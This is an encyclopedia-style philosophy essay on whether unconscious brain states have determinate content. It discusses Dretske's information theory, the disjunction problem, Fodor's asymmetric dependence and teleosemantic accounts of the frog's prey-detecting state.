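# Unconscious Representation and Unconscious Thought: The Problem of Indeterminate Content

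## What it is to carry information, to represent and to think

An unconscious representation is a state of a brain or a machine that stands for something in the world without anyone being aware of it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such states to explain a great deal of perception, memory and movement. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them are thoughts, and much of the disagreement concerns content, which is what a state represents, for example that there is a fly to the left. A state's causes and effects often fit several contents equally well, so it is unclear whether the state has any one of them in particular. Philosophers call this the problem of indeterminate content.

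When a woman looks at a table, some nerve cells early in her visual pathway fire strongly if a boundary between light and dark falls at a particular angle on a particular part of her retina. A second later she thinks that the table has a sharp edge. Both the firing and the thought depend on the edge, and both may help her avoid bumping into it. But she can ask herself whether the thought is true, give it up if she feels the table and finds it rounded, and conclude from it that her toddler should play elsewhere. She can do none of this with the firing. It is also hard to say what the firing is about. A shadow or a painted line would have caused it too, so it might be about the edge of an object, a change in brightness, or just the pattern of light on the retina. The firing may be a simpler version of what the thought is, or it may be a different sort of thing to which scientists have extended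 the same words. The question is which of these is right, and what an unconscious state would need to count as a thought.

### From information to thought

The firing at least carries information about the edge. A state carries information about a condition when the two are correlated, so that the state makes the condition certain or more probable. The American philosopher Fred Dretske, who built a theory of mind on this relation, called such states "natural signs". The relation holds whether or not anyone reads the signs. Feser (2010) reviews Dretske's examples: expanding metal is a sign of rising temperature, a river flowing north is a sign that the ground slopes down to the north, and spots on the face are a sign of measles.

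Tracking is a wider notion. A state tracks a feature of the world if it has some regular causal, informational or functional relation to that feature. For example, the metal strip in an old thermostat tracks the temperature of the room.

A representation, by contrast, has a content that can be correct or incorrect. Spots caused by an allergy don't indicate measles, but they don't misrepresent anything either. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" does misrepresent an empty tank, because its function is to show the fuel level. Dretske tried to use this idea of a function to explain how natural signs can become representations. As the philosopher Stephen Stich describes the account, an animal's internal state at first merely indicates some condition, such as the presence of food. Conditioning then links that state to a movement because the state indicates food. Indicating food thereby becomes the state's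 function, so the state now represents food, and it misrepresents if it occurs when there is no food. Dretske was willing to call a state that shapes behaviour in this way a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". Many philosophers think that belief requires much more, and some doubt that a function of this kind is enough even for representation.

The content of a state can usually be expressed in a clause beginning with "that". Believing that it will rain tomorrow and hoping that it will rain tomorrow are different states with the same content. Two states can also concern the same object but differ in content. In an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality*, the Evening Star and the Morning Star are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe something of one and not of the other.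 This is a problem for the idea that content is nothing more than tracking, since anything that tracks the Evening Star also tracks the Morning Star.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, or having content. It has no special connection to doing things on purpose. One of its odd features is that a thought can be about something that does not exist. For example, people can wonder about the streets of Shangri-La, a fictional place.

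A state's phenomenal character is what it is like for someone to be in that state. Seeing red, hearing a crash and being in pain all have phenomenal character. A dreamless sleeper's nervous system may register the position of her limbs without it feeling like anything to her, in which case that state has no phenomenal character.

A thought is an occurrent state, one that happens at a particular time, and its content can be judged true or false and used in reasoning. The woman's thought about the table is an example. Her lifelong belief that grass is green, which she keeps while asleep, is a standing state and not a thought in this sense. The definition leaves open whether a thought must be conscious, because that is what the dispute is about.

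### Indeterminate content and its near neighbours

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes the standard example of indeterminate content, an inner state of a frog. A small dark object moving across the frog's visual field triggers the state, and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild such objects are often flies, which are food. So the state might mean that there is a fly at a certain place, that there is food there, or only that there is a small, dark, moving thing there. The mechanism and its evolutionary history seem to fit all three readings.

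If there is a fact about which of these contents the state has, its content is determinate. If there is no such fact, its content is indeterminate. An air-gun pellet brings out the difference. When a pellet flies past and the frog snaps at it, the state is correct if it means "small dark moving thing" and mistaken if it means "fly". If its content is indeterminate between the two, there is no fact about whether the state was correct. (An implausible content is a separate complaint. A theory on which the state is definitely about the light on the frog's retina gives it a determinate content, though arguably the wrong one.)

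Indeterminacy differs from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because no exact number of hairs divides the bald from the rest, but it is clear what sort of condition the word concerns, and only borderline heads cause trouble. With the frog, it is unsettled which condition matters, and a pellet is not a borderline case of a fly. Bergman nevertheless argues that the two phenomena are closely analogous. Evolution leaves a limited and orderly range of candidates, from what the frog's eye can pick up to what nourishes it, much as a vague word leaves a limited range of ways to make it precise. Both are much more limited than the indeterminacy that Saul Kripke described, in which a speaker's past use of a word is compatible with any future use. Bergman adds that a sentence with the frog state's indeterminacy would still be of some use to a talking frog deciding what to do. That seems right, but it is less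 clear that the frog could judge the sentence to be true, at least with a pellet in view.

The word "bank" is ambiguous, but someone who says that she is going to the bank normally has one meaning in mind, and that settles what she has said. No comparable fact settles the content of an indeterminate state. Bergman's own suggestion does make indeterminacy more like ambiguity, since it treats an indeterminate state as having several contents at once, each useful for explaining something different about the animal. The frog's state would then be rather like a pun, and in front of the pellet it would be correct in one of its contents and incorrect in another.

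Indeterminate content also differs from content that is merely unknown. No one can read Linear A, a script of Minoan Crete, but the scribes presumably meant something by it, and our ignorance does not change what they meant. Bergman thinks the frog's state is different. Theorists cannot agree even on which content a good theory ought to assign to it, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is right. This disagreement is suggestive but not very strong evidence, because philosophers have long disagreed about many things that may well have answers.

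The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a thought experiment about a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth. According to the argument, the Martian still could not tell whether people are thinking about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts, since wherever there is one there is the other. If so, either there is no fact about which of the two people think about, or something other than the physical facts settles it. Anyone who believes that the physical facts settle everything about the mind, and that people do think about rabbits, will say that the Martian has overlooked something.

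Lastly, indeterminate content can be confused with disjunctive content, which has an "or" in it. Someone peering into a dark field can think that the animal there is a horse or a cow. This thought is determinate, and either animal makes it true. Likewise, if the frog's state meant "fly or pellet", the pellet would make it correct. In *The Quality of Thought*, Pitt (2024) relies on this distinction to criticise Uriah Kriegel's proposal that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would find in it. Pitt objects that a state may be open to a great many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, so either its content is an enormous disjunction or there is no fact of the matter about which interpretation is correct.

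### Whose state it is, and whether it could become conscious

People ordinarily ascribe mental states to one another, as in "she recognised the painting" or "he judged the competition". Cognitive scientists also ascribe them to parts of people. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include a brain region that "recognizes" faces and an early visual system that "judges" depth from differences between the two eyes' images. In 1969, Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" for states of the whole person and "subpersonal" for states of some part of the mind or brain. The firing of the edge-detecting cells is subpersonal, and the thought about the table is personal.

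Some philosophers think scientists who talk this way are simply mistaken, because they credit a part of a person with what only the whole person can do. Dennett replied that parts of the brain really do engage in processes "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that this likeness justifies extending the words to them. He may well be right, but these processes could still lack whatever makes a person's belief true or false.

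A state can be unconscious without being subpersonal. Most people believe that oranges are not green but have never considered the matter. The belief is still theirs, and it shows when someone asks them to pick out the green fruit. Calling a state "subpersonal" also doesn't settle what it is. According to Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Dennett distinguished kinds of explanation, and philosophers of psychology have often conflated this with Stich's distinction between beliefs and states that fall short of belief. A personal and a subpersonal explanation can pick out the same state, so we need a further argument to show that a state with a subpersonal description is not also a thought.

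Being unconscious at the moment also differs from being unable to become conscious. In *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1912) starts from memory, in which an idea leaves consciousness and later comes back unchanged. He calls ideas that can return without difficulty "foreconscious" (now usually "preconscious"). Other ideas stay out of consciousness however strong they are. He illustrates this with an experiment by Hippolyte Bernheim, who told a hypnotised person to carry out an action at a set time after waking. At that time the person felt the impulse and acted on it, but did not remember the order. Freud concludes that the order was active and unconscious at once.

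Even so, Freud thought that psychoanalysis could make such ideas conscious, so they are hidden because of resistance and not because of the kind of state they are. By contrast, no amount of therapy will turn the firing of the edge-detecting cells into something the woman is aware of thinking. John Searle uses the term "deep unconscious" for states that are the wrong kind to become conscious even in principle, and he denies that any of them have intentionality.

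### How the question arose

The modern discussion begins with Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) made directedness towards an object a mark of mental phenomena. Brentano also held that every mental act is directed secondarily at itself, so that someone who hears a tone is thereby aware of hearing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* explains that this rules out unconscious mental acts, and that Brentano took supposed examples to be conscious acts of very low intensity.

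Freud, a former student of Brentano's, separated the mental from the conscious. He anticipated the objection that an idea outside consciousness is only a physical disposition to have the idea again, and answered that this begs the question by treating "conscious" and "psychical" as synonyms. The psychologists who modelled the brain on the computer from the 1950s onwards went further. Freud still attributed unconscious wishes to the patient, whereas these psychologists attributed the storage and transformation of information to subsystems the person might know nothing about.

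If there is content without consciousness, something else has to explain it. From the 1970s, philosophers tried to explain content in terms a natural scientist could accept, such as causes, information and biological function. Such a theory has to explain, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), why the thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms forming, and not about pigs flying or nothing at all. Dennis Stampe published a causal theory in 1977, and Dretske's book on information followed in 1981. From 1984, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others developed teleosemantics, which makes content depend on what a state, or the system using it, was selected to do.

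Dissatisfaction with these theories led philosophers to bring consciousness back into accounts of intentionality. Kriegel (2013) traces the revival from papers by Brian Loar in 1987 and Colin McGinn in 1988, and finds that Brentano already held its most extreme form, the view that all intentionality belongs to experience. *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990) argues that much of what the sciences of the mind describe as unconscious representation is really neurophysiology. By the 2000s the approach was known as the phenomenal intentionality theory.

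Its opponents find it hard to take seriously as a general account. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini calls it a "nonstarter" because much intentionality is unconscious. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget replied that the representation neuroscientists study might turn out to be the same thing as the aboutness people notice in their own thoughts, but that someone has to show this rather than assume it. Their reply seems correct on this point. It is well established that brains contain unconscious representations in the scientists' sense, but it does not follow that brains contain unconscious thoughts.

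### Two ways to fall short of thought

Pitt also distinguishes carrying information and representing from thinking. He concedes that some unconscious states carry information or represent, and even that they have intentionality "in some sense". But he denies that this makes them thoughts, because their content is either indeterminate or not "thinkable or judgeable".

Pitt's condition requires content to be determinate in the sense that there is a fact about which of several competing contents a state has. The content need not be perfectly precise. The thought that the table has a sharp edge is vague about how sharp the edge is, but it is still a thought. In the frog's case, there seems to be no fact about which of the competing contents its state has.

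Judgeable content is content that the system whose state it is could accept or reject as true. A state's content can be fully determinate without being judgeable. Suppose a woman is looking at the edge of a table, and a state in her early visual system definitely means that the images in her two eyes differ by a tenth of a degree at a certain point. Being in that state does not by itself enable her to wonder whether this is so, doubt it, or draw a conclusion from it. Her visual system uses the state to work out how far away the edge is, and whether using content in that way could ever amount to accepting it as true depends on what judging is.

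## Why carrying information does not settle what a state is about

The firing of an edge-detecting cell carries information about both the edge of the table and the light on the retina. Anyone who explains content in terms of information therefore has to say which information determines the content. Dretske made the most exact attempt, using the definition of information from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

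### Dretske's definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition in terms of probability. Call the signal r, the thing it concerns s, and the receiver's background knowledge k. The signal carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that s is F when the signal and the receiver's background knowledge together make it certain that s is F, but the background knowledge alone does not. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading guarantees that there is some. What the receiver already knows can change what information a signal carries. A chess player who hears that her opponent's knight is not on one square learns where it is if she already knows that it could only be on that square or one other.

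The probabilities have to reflect laws, not coincidences. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if both are equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if the room next door cooled. This makes information somewhat selective, as thought is. If all the spheres in some place are plastic only by coincidence, a state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic.

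Dretske required a probability of 1 for a signal to carry information. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske had several reasons for the requirement. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could give "it is red" and "it is round" a probability of 0.91 each but "it is red and round" a probability below 0.9, so it would carry the two pieces of information separately but not together. Information would also be lost in transmission, since a fairly reliable copy of a fairly reliable copy may not be reliable enough. The requirement also fits the connection between information and knowledge, since someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and it would be odd to say that she has the information that it is.

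One objection is that hardly anything in nature is certain. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly behave like putty. Dretske answers that we treat some conditions as fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. He calls these "channel conditions" and admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in choosing them. This is a minor problem in engineering, where someone has a purpose in using the voltmeter. It is a bigger problem for a theory of content, because if the choice depends on somebody's purposes, then what one state means depends on another state that already has content.

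### Why such a state could never be mistaken

A signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. On Dretske's view, false information is not a kind of information. If the content of a state were just the information it carries, that content would be true whenever the state occurred, but thoughts are often false.

To see what this does to an ordinary mistake, take a state in a farmer's brain that we would like to say means "horse". Suppose it becomes active 1,000 times. Horses cause 980 of these activations, and cows that the farmer sees in the dark cause the other 20. If we treat the frequencies as the probabilities that the laws of nature give, and suppose that nothing else can set the state off, then:

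- P(horse | active) = 980/1,000 = 0.98
- P(cow in the dark | active) = 20/1,000 = 0.02
- P(horse or cow in the dark | active) = 1,000/1,000 = 1

Of these three contents, only the disjunction has a probability of 1, though some vaguer contents that follow from it, such as "animal", do too. So the state carries the information that there is a horse or a cow in the dark, but not that there is a horse. If information fixes content, the farmer was right on all 20 nights when he seemed to take a cow for a horse.

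This is the disjunction problem, which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor named in 1984. Some concepts may really be disjunctive, but as Mendelovici and Bourget point out in *Naturalizing intentionality*, we know that our own concept of a horse is not. That seems a good objection when the state is a conscious thought, but it has less force when the state is unconscious, like the frog's, because nobody knows independently what the frog's state means, and "fly or pellet" might be the right answer.

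Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would let the farmer's state mean "horse" and count the 20 cows as mistakes. But suppose that 960 of the 1,000 animals are brown, including all the cows. Then only 940 are brown horses, so the state carries the information that there is a horse and that there is something brown, but not that there is a brown horse. The content would also depend on how many cows passed. If sixty more passed on dark nights, the probability of a horse would fall to about 0.92, and the state would stop meaning "horse" although nothing about the farmer had changed. It is also unclear whether a state has to be reliable at all to have a content. A nervous deer's alarm might mean "wolf" even if wolves cause only one alarm in fifty.

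### Where the surplus contents come from

Pitt calls the general difficulty the Proliferation Problem. Too many things stand in the right causal relation to a state for that relation to pick out just one. He traces this excess to three sources.

The farmer's cows illustrate what he calls causal spread, in which different things cause the same state on different occasions. Not all of these occasions are mistakes. Boghossian notes in *Naturalizing Content* that musing about horses may lead someone to think about cows, which is not an error. But if a state means whatever can cause it, the thought about cows means "cow or horse-thought". By Dretske's definition, spread produces disjunctive content, because no single cause has a probability of 1. Pitt adds that spread can also be seen as a case of indeterminacy, because if all the causes are equally good candidates for fixing the content, there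 is no fact about which of them does.

Properties that always occur together also leave a state with too many candidate contents. W. V. O. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist who finds that the speakers of an unknown language assent to "gavagai" when and only when a rabbit is present. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, lists some of the translations that Quine thought equally good, such as "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "instantaneous temporal stage of a rabbit". The linguist cannot find a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts, and neither can a brain. Suppose that a state becomes active 1,000 times and that a rabbit causes it every time. Given the state, the probability that a rabbit is present is 1, but so is the probability that undetached rabbit parts are present. Better light, which would have ruled out the farmer's cows, would not separate these two candidates.

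The content here is most naturally described as indeterminate, since several contents meet the condition and nothing determines which of them the state has. Pitt allows that one could again call it disjunctive, so that the state means "rabbit or undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stage or...". But this disjunction is true in exactly the same circumstances as each of its members, so the disjunctive reading would change only what the animal was thinking, if it was thinking, and never whether the state was correct.

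Dretske had a rule for choosing among several pieces of information. Whatever carries the information that a figure is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, so the second piece nests inside the first. As Cohen explains, Dretske took a state's content to be information that does not nest inside any other information the state carries. The rule works for squares but fails for rabbits, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" each nest inside the other, so neither can be the content. Dretske conceded only that a state could not have one of two such contents without the other. Cohen thinks the problem is worse than this, and he seems to be right.

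The last source of indeterminacy is the depth of the causal chain. A horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the farmer's retina, and the image causes activity in his visual cortex before the "horse" state becomes active. The chain also runs back through the horse's parents and eventually to the Big Bang. Galen Strawson's "stopping problem" is the question of where along this chain the content lies. As Pitt observes, we want the farmer's state to misrepresent a cow as a horse, but we do not want it to represent a retinal image at all, even mistakenly.

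Dretske's definition arguably excludes the Big Bang, which is just as certain when the state is inactive, but it does not exclude the horse's parents or the retinal image. If we ignore the cows and assume that a single retinal pattern accompanies every activation, the pattern and the horse both have a probability of 1. The content is then indeterminate between them, although Dretske's rule would choose the pattern, since the information about the horse is nested in the information about the pattern. In practice the farmer may see, hear or smell the horse, so the only sensory candidate with a probability of 1 is a long disjunction of sights, sounds and smells. Depth therefore leaves the content indeterminate, and some of the candidates are disjunctive.

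### Learning periods and ideal conditions

A stuck fuel gauge can be wrong because it has a function, and Dretske thought that brain states acquire similar functions through learning. A child sees birds and other things, and adults correct her until some state in her brain responds consistently to birds. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she is in a state that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so her belief is false. The farmer would be mistaken about the 20 cows for the same reason, provided he learned about horses in daylight.

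The proposal also separates some properties that go together by law. All water contains oxygen, so whenever a child learning about water gets the information that something is water, she also gets the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske argues that she still does not acquire a concept of oxygen, because she would not respond to rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. This is a good answer, and it shows that a learner's sensitivities can be narrower than the information she receives. But it works only if some samples have one property and lack the other. There are no such samples for rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because a child who is shown one is always shown the other.

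Fodor's objection concerns cases where the properties do not occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a student who has learned to recognise dogs and who, just after her training ends, takes a fox for a dog. If she had met the fox just before the end, it would have had the same effect on her. So we could equally say that she learned to respond to dogs or foxes, and that she is now right. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her about dogs does not solve the problem, because the content of that intention also needs explaining. A defender of Dretske could appeal instead to the teacher's correction, which is a physical event, but the training would then have to correct the student about everything she could ever mistake for a dog, and no actual training does.

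Cohen mentions further problems. Learning seems to have no definite end, and innate states have no learning period. A child can also learn what aardvarks are from picture books, even though every activation during the learning period then carries information about pictures of aardvarks and none about aardvarks themselves.

Another way to exclude the cows is to say that a state means whatever would cause it in ideal conditions. Stampe's causal theory of 1977 contained a version of this idea. The rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, even though a terrible year may leave no ring, because a tree adds one ring a year in normal weather. Likewise, only horses activate the farmer's state in good light, so the probability of a horse, given the state, rises to 1. This treats good light as one of Dretske's channel conditions, but leaves open why good light should be the standard. According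 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected that the state might mean "horse" in good light and "horse or cow" in bad light. Calling good light ideal doesn't explain why the state should mean the same thing in bad light.

It is also hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing the content. Cohen observes that looking through a microscope is a good way to find out whether there is a paramecium in the room and a hopeless way to find out whether there is an aardvark. A person's other beliefs matter as well. In an example of Boghossian's, someone in Australia sees a currawong, believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, and concludes that it is a magpie. He may have a perfect view of the bird. To exclude this case, the ideal conditions must include his not having that false belief, and we can only identify the belief by its content. (Some philosophers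 define good conditions by what evolution selected a mechanism to do, which is a different theory with problems of its own.)

Boghossian thinks no list of conditions could be good enough. He imagines a liquid, ABC, that differs chemically from water but behaves differently only in gravity so strong that it would kill anyone nearby. In any conditions a person could survive, ABC would make her think "water". Yet most people who consider the case would say ABC is not water, just as fool's gold is not gold. If they are right, a thinker can mean one thing and not another even when she couldn't tell the two apart in the best conditions available to her.

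### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor, who had once defended an ideal-conditions theory, came to think the whole approach was misguided. Real cows make people think of cows, but so do pictures, questions, other thoughts and sometimes cats. The thoughts mean "cow" in every case, which he called the robustness of meaning. Boghossian quotes Fodor's complaint that the earlier theories appeal to circumstances in which a thought can have only one kind of cause, when they should pick out the right cause from among the many it actually has.

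His own proposal compares the causal links with one another. Horses activate the farmer's state, and so do cows in the dark. If horses lost the power to activate it, cows in the dark would lose it too, because they only activate it when the farmer takes them for horses. But if cows lost the power, say because the farmer bought a good torch, horses would keep it. So the link from cows depends on the link from horses, and the link from horses does not depend on the link from cows. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. In the 1990 version that Cohen sets out, a state means "horse" if:

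1. it is a law that horses cause the state;
2. horses have actually caused it on some occasions; and
3. for any other property whose instances actually cause the state because they have that property, this link depends asymmetrically on the link from horses.

One advantage of the proposal is that frequencies no longer matter. The farmer's state could mean "horse" even if cows caused 980 of the activations and horses only 20, and the deer's alarm can mean "wolf" although most alarms are false. Another advantage is that the dependence concerns how things stand at a given moment, not how they came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this restriction with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation is not a thought about food. The restriction also helps with the child and her picture books, since Fodor held that once she has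 the concept, pictures of aardvarks activate it only because aardvarks would.

The most common objection to the theory is that it assumes what it is meant to explain. Pitt asks why, if horses stopped activating a person's "horse" state, zebras in the mist would stop activating it too. The intuitive answer is that the state means "horse" and people mistake the zebras for horses. If so, the theory cannot use this dependence to explain the meaning, because the meaning explains the dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the state is a neurochemical event. A well-placed microelectrode could presumably produce it whether or not horses could, so the link from microelectrodes would not depend on the link from horses.

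According to Cohen, Fodor defended his account by saying that he was offering only a sufficient condition. He wanted to show how a physical state could mean something, so he had to show only that a state that met the conditions would mean "horse", not that any human state meets them. He also sometimes suggested that the dependence between laws is basic and needs no analysis in terms of what would happen if a link broke.

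Fodor's conditions are not strictly circular, because they mention laws, causes and dependence but never meaning. But even a sufficient condition needs some support for the claim that a state which met it would have the right content, and that support depends on what, apart from meaning, could produce the dependence. The most obvious candidate is the horsey look that horses have and that some cows have in the dark. If the farmer's brain stopped responding to that look, neither horses nor cows in the dark would activate the state. If his brain stayed the same but horses came to look quite different, horses would no longer activate the state, but cows in the dark still would. So the links from horses and from cows both depend on the link from the horsey look, and by Fodor's conditions the state means the look and not the animal, which is the stopping problem again.

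Fodor replied that the other links have no single look to depend on. In a passage Boghossian quotes, he says the "barest whiff or glimpse of cow" is enough for a suitably attuned observer, and that with the right background theory almost any stimulus could make someone think of a cow. The nearby causes therefore form an open-ended disjunction, and he denied that a simple concept could refer to such a disjunction. Boghossian accepts the reply only for the sake of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it moves the problem elsewhere, because if many different sights and sounds can each sustain the link with dogs, there may be no fundamental link left, and the state would get no content from the theory. Fodor's reply also relies on how much people know about cows and how freely they reason about them, so it does not help with an edge-detecting cell, which has no background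 theory and responds to a narrow range of patterns on the retina. His theory seems to make the cell represent the pattern and not the edge of the table.

Boghossian also argues that asymmetric dependence amounts to an ideal-conditions theory. For horses to be the cause on which the others depend, there must be some possible situation, closer to the actual one than its rivals, in which only horses activate the state. That situation then plays the same role as the ideal conditions. Fodor answered that such situations would break the laws of nature, whereas the older theories needed situations that the laws allow. Boghossian accepts this difference but does not think it helps, since ABC would still do to a person whatever water would do. Fodor's second condition was partly a response to this kind of case. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never made anyone think of water, so the thought is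 not about it. Boghossian then asks us to imagine traces of ABC in our own lakes, where it would sometimes make people think "water" but would still, intuitively, be an impurity. The condition also requires Fodor to say that the concept of a unicorn is built from simpler concepts, since no unicorn has ever caused a thought.

Quine's example of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts is even harder for the asymmetric dependence theory. Cohen points out that there could not be an aardvark without undetached aardvark parts, so one can never activate a state without the other. This means that neither one's link to the state can depend asymmetrically on the other's, and the theory implies that the state means both, or else their disjunction. Fodor came to accept this, and in 1994 he appealed to the inferences people draw from their thoughts to settle which of the two those thoughts mean.

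### Whether some properties are better candidates than others

In the post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked whether the attempt to explain content in natural terms had failed. Frances Egan replied that none of the naturalistic theories picks out content as fine-grained as we ordinarily suppose thoughts to have, because a state that stands in some relation to cows stands in the same relation to cow stages and undetached cow parts. Daniel Weiskopf agreed that the problem was probably unsolvable with the resources available to these theories.

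Dan Ryder was surprised that anyone would give up because of Quine's examples. Protons attract electrons, he said, and no one worries that undetached proton parts might be doing the attracting instead. Good causal explanations mention some properties and not others. If the best explanation of why a state becomes active mentions rabbits and not their undetached parts, then the state is about rabbits. Anyone who rejects this reasoning must also reject much of science.

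This seems to be the best reply for someone who, unlike Pitt, wants to explain content without appealing to experience. It treats the rabbit parts as a general problem about explanation, which every theory has, rather than a special problem about minds. But it adds to Dretske's definition, since probability does not make a rabbit a more natural thing than its parts. It also helps only when one of the candidates is strange, and in the same discussion Ken Aizawa offered an example in which they are all ordinary properties. Colour vision may have evolved in primates because it helped them to find fruit, and a state in a monkey's visual system might represent something red and roundish, or a fruit, or something nutritious. The colour and shape of the fruit explain why the state becomes active, and its nutritional value explains why monkeys with such states did well, so the best causal explanations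 of the state mention more than one of these properties.

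## Whether biological function, inferential role or use settles it

Defenders of teleosemantics try to choose between candidate contents, such as the fruit's colour and its nutritional value, by looking at how the monkey's state came about. On their theories, a state means what evolution (or, in some versions, learning) selected it to indicate, or what had to be the case for the systems that use it to do their job. They hope that a history of selection leaves fewer candidates than a correlation does.

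### How selection makes room for error

An organ can have a function that it fails to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection favoured earlier pineal glands for secreting it. Suppose natural selection likewise favoured a state in some animal because it occurred when food was near. The state is then supposed to occur when food is near, and it misrepresents if it occurs when no food is near.

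A state can represent something without reliably indicating it. Beavers splash the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. In Ruth Millikan's theory, a splash means danger because the correspondence between splashes and danger explains how diving helped earlier beavers survive. Splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to help beavers survive, so most splashes could be false alarms.

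Theorists disagree about which part of the history matters. In a frog, the visual system produces the state, and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue uses it. Millikan emphasises what the tongue mechanism needs, while Karen Neander emphasises what causes a properly working visual system to produce the state. A review of Neander's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls hers by far the most developed theory of that type.

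### What frogs and toads respond to

The frog in this debate comes from an experiment by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects but not to straight edges or changes in lighting. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The frog's behaviour is about as selective. It will leap at anything of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

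Lettvin and colleagues named the fibres "net convexity detectors", after the curved dark edges that excite them, and were also tempted to call them "bug perceivers", after what the fibres are good for. Philosophers usually discuss a later state, the one that triggers the tongue, but much of their dispute is about which kind of name is right.

The toad's equivalent lies deeper in the brain. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes experiments with a black stripe. Toads turned towards the stripe and snapped when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but kept still when it moved sideways. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fired strongly at the "worm" shortly before the toad turned, but only once or twice when the stripe moved sideways. Electrically stimulating the layer containing these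 cells set off prey-catching as if prey were present. When the experimenters destroyed a region that normally inhibits the cells, the cells and the toad no longer responded differently to the two movements.

This is good evidence that the toad has an internal state that sorts objects and guides its behaviour, but not evidence about which content the state has. Ewert prefers "prey-detectors" to "worm detectors" because the cells also respond to things that are not wormlike. But he defines prey as whatever toads try to catch, and they will try to catch a strip of card. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, points out that the choice of content determines what counts as a mistake, as it does for the frog and the pellet. If the state means "food", the toad is mistaken when it enters the state in response to the card. If it means "something wormlike", the toad would be mistaken if it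 entered the state in response to a stunned cricket being pulled along sideways, as a toad with brain damage might. More recordings seem unlikely to settle the question, since people who disagree about the content can agree about everything that activates the cells.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Millikan holds that the frog's state means there is frog food at a certain place and time. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when the state coincided with food. The state does not mean that there is light on the retina, because that light never fed a frog. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but these are present whether or not the state occurs, so they are not part of what it means. On this account, the state is false when an air-gun pellet causes it.

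One objection is that this reasoning makes the content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system cannot detect signs of infection or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing states that match such conditions. This reply probably does not rule out "uninfected food" while keeping "food", because a small dark moving shape makes both more likely.

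Paul Pietroski's objection uses imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to look at something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan accepts that the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag, so it is hard to believe that its state is about snorf at all.

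David Papineau asks what the frog's tongue mechanism does apart from the contributions of other systems. In 2016 he answered that it catches flying insects, so the frog's state means that a flying insect is present and is false when a pellet triggers it. Bergman points out that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison, so it is unclear why the mechanism's job is to catch flying insects and not, say, non-poisonous ones. Papineau had earlier held that the states of animals without beliefs and desires have no determinate contents.

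Nicholas Shea's theory gives a similar result for a different reason. He looks for the correlation that most directly explains how a system came to produce its useful results. The correlation with small dark things helps explain the frog's meals only because those things were usually insects, and so food. This favours insects or food over small dark things, though Shea allows that some indeterminacy remains.

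Neander holds that the state means there is something small, dark and moving. A system can only have been selected for sensitivities it had, and no frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutritional value. The pellet therefore makes the state true, and the frog is unlucky but not mistaken. Frogs can still make mistakes on this view, as when certain kinds of brain damage lead them to try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander's account also fits the practice of vision scientists, who usually suppose that the visual system represents an object's surface features before anything else about it.

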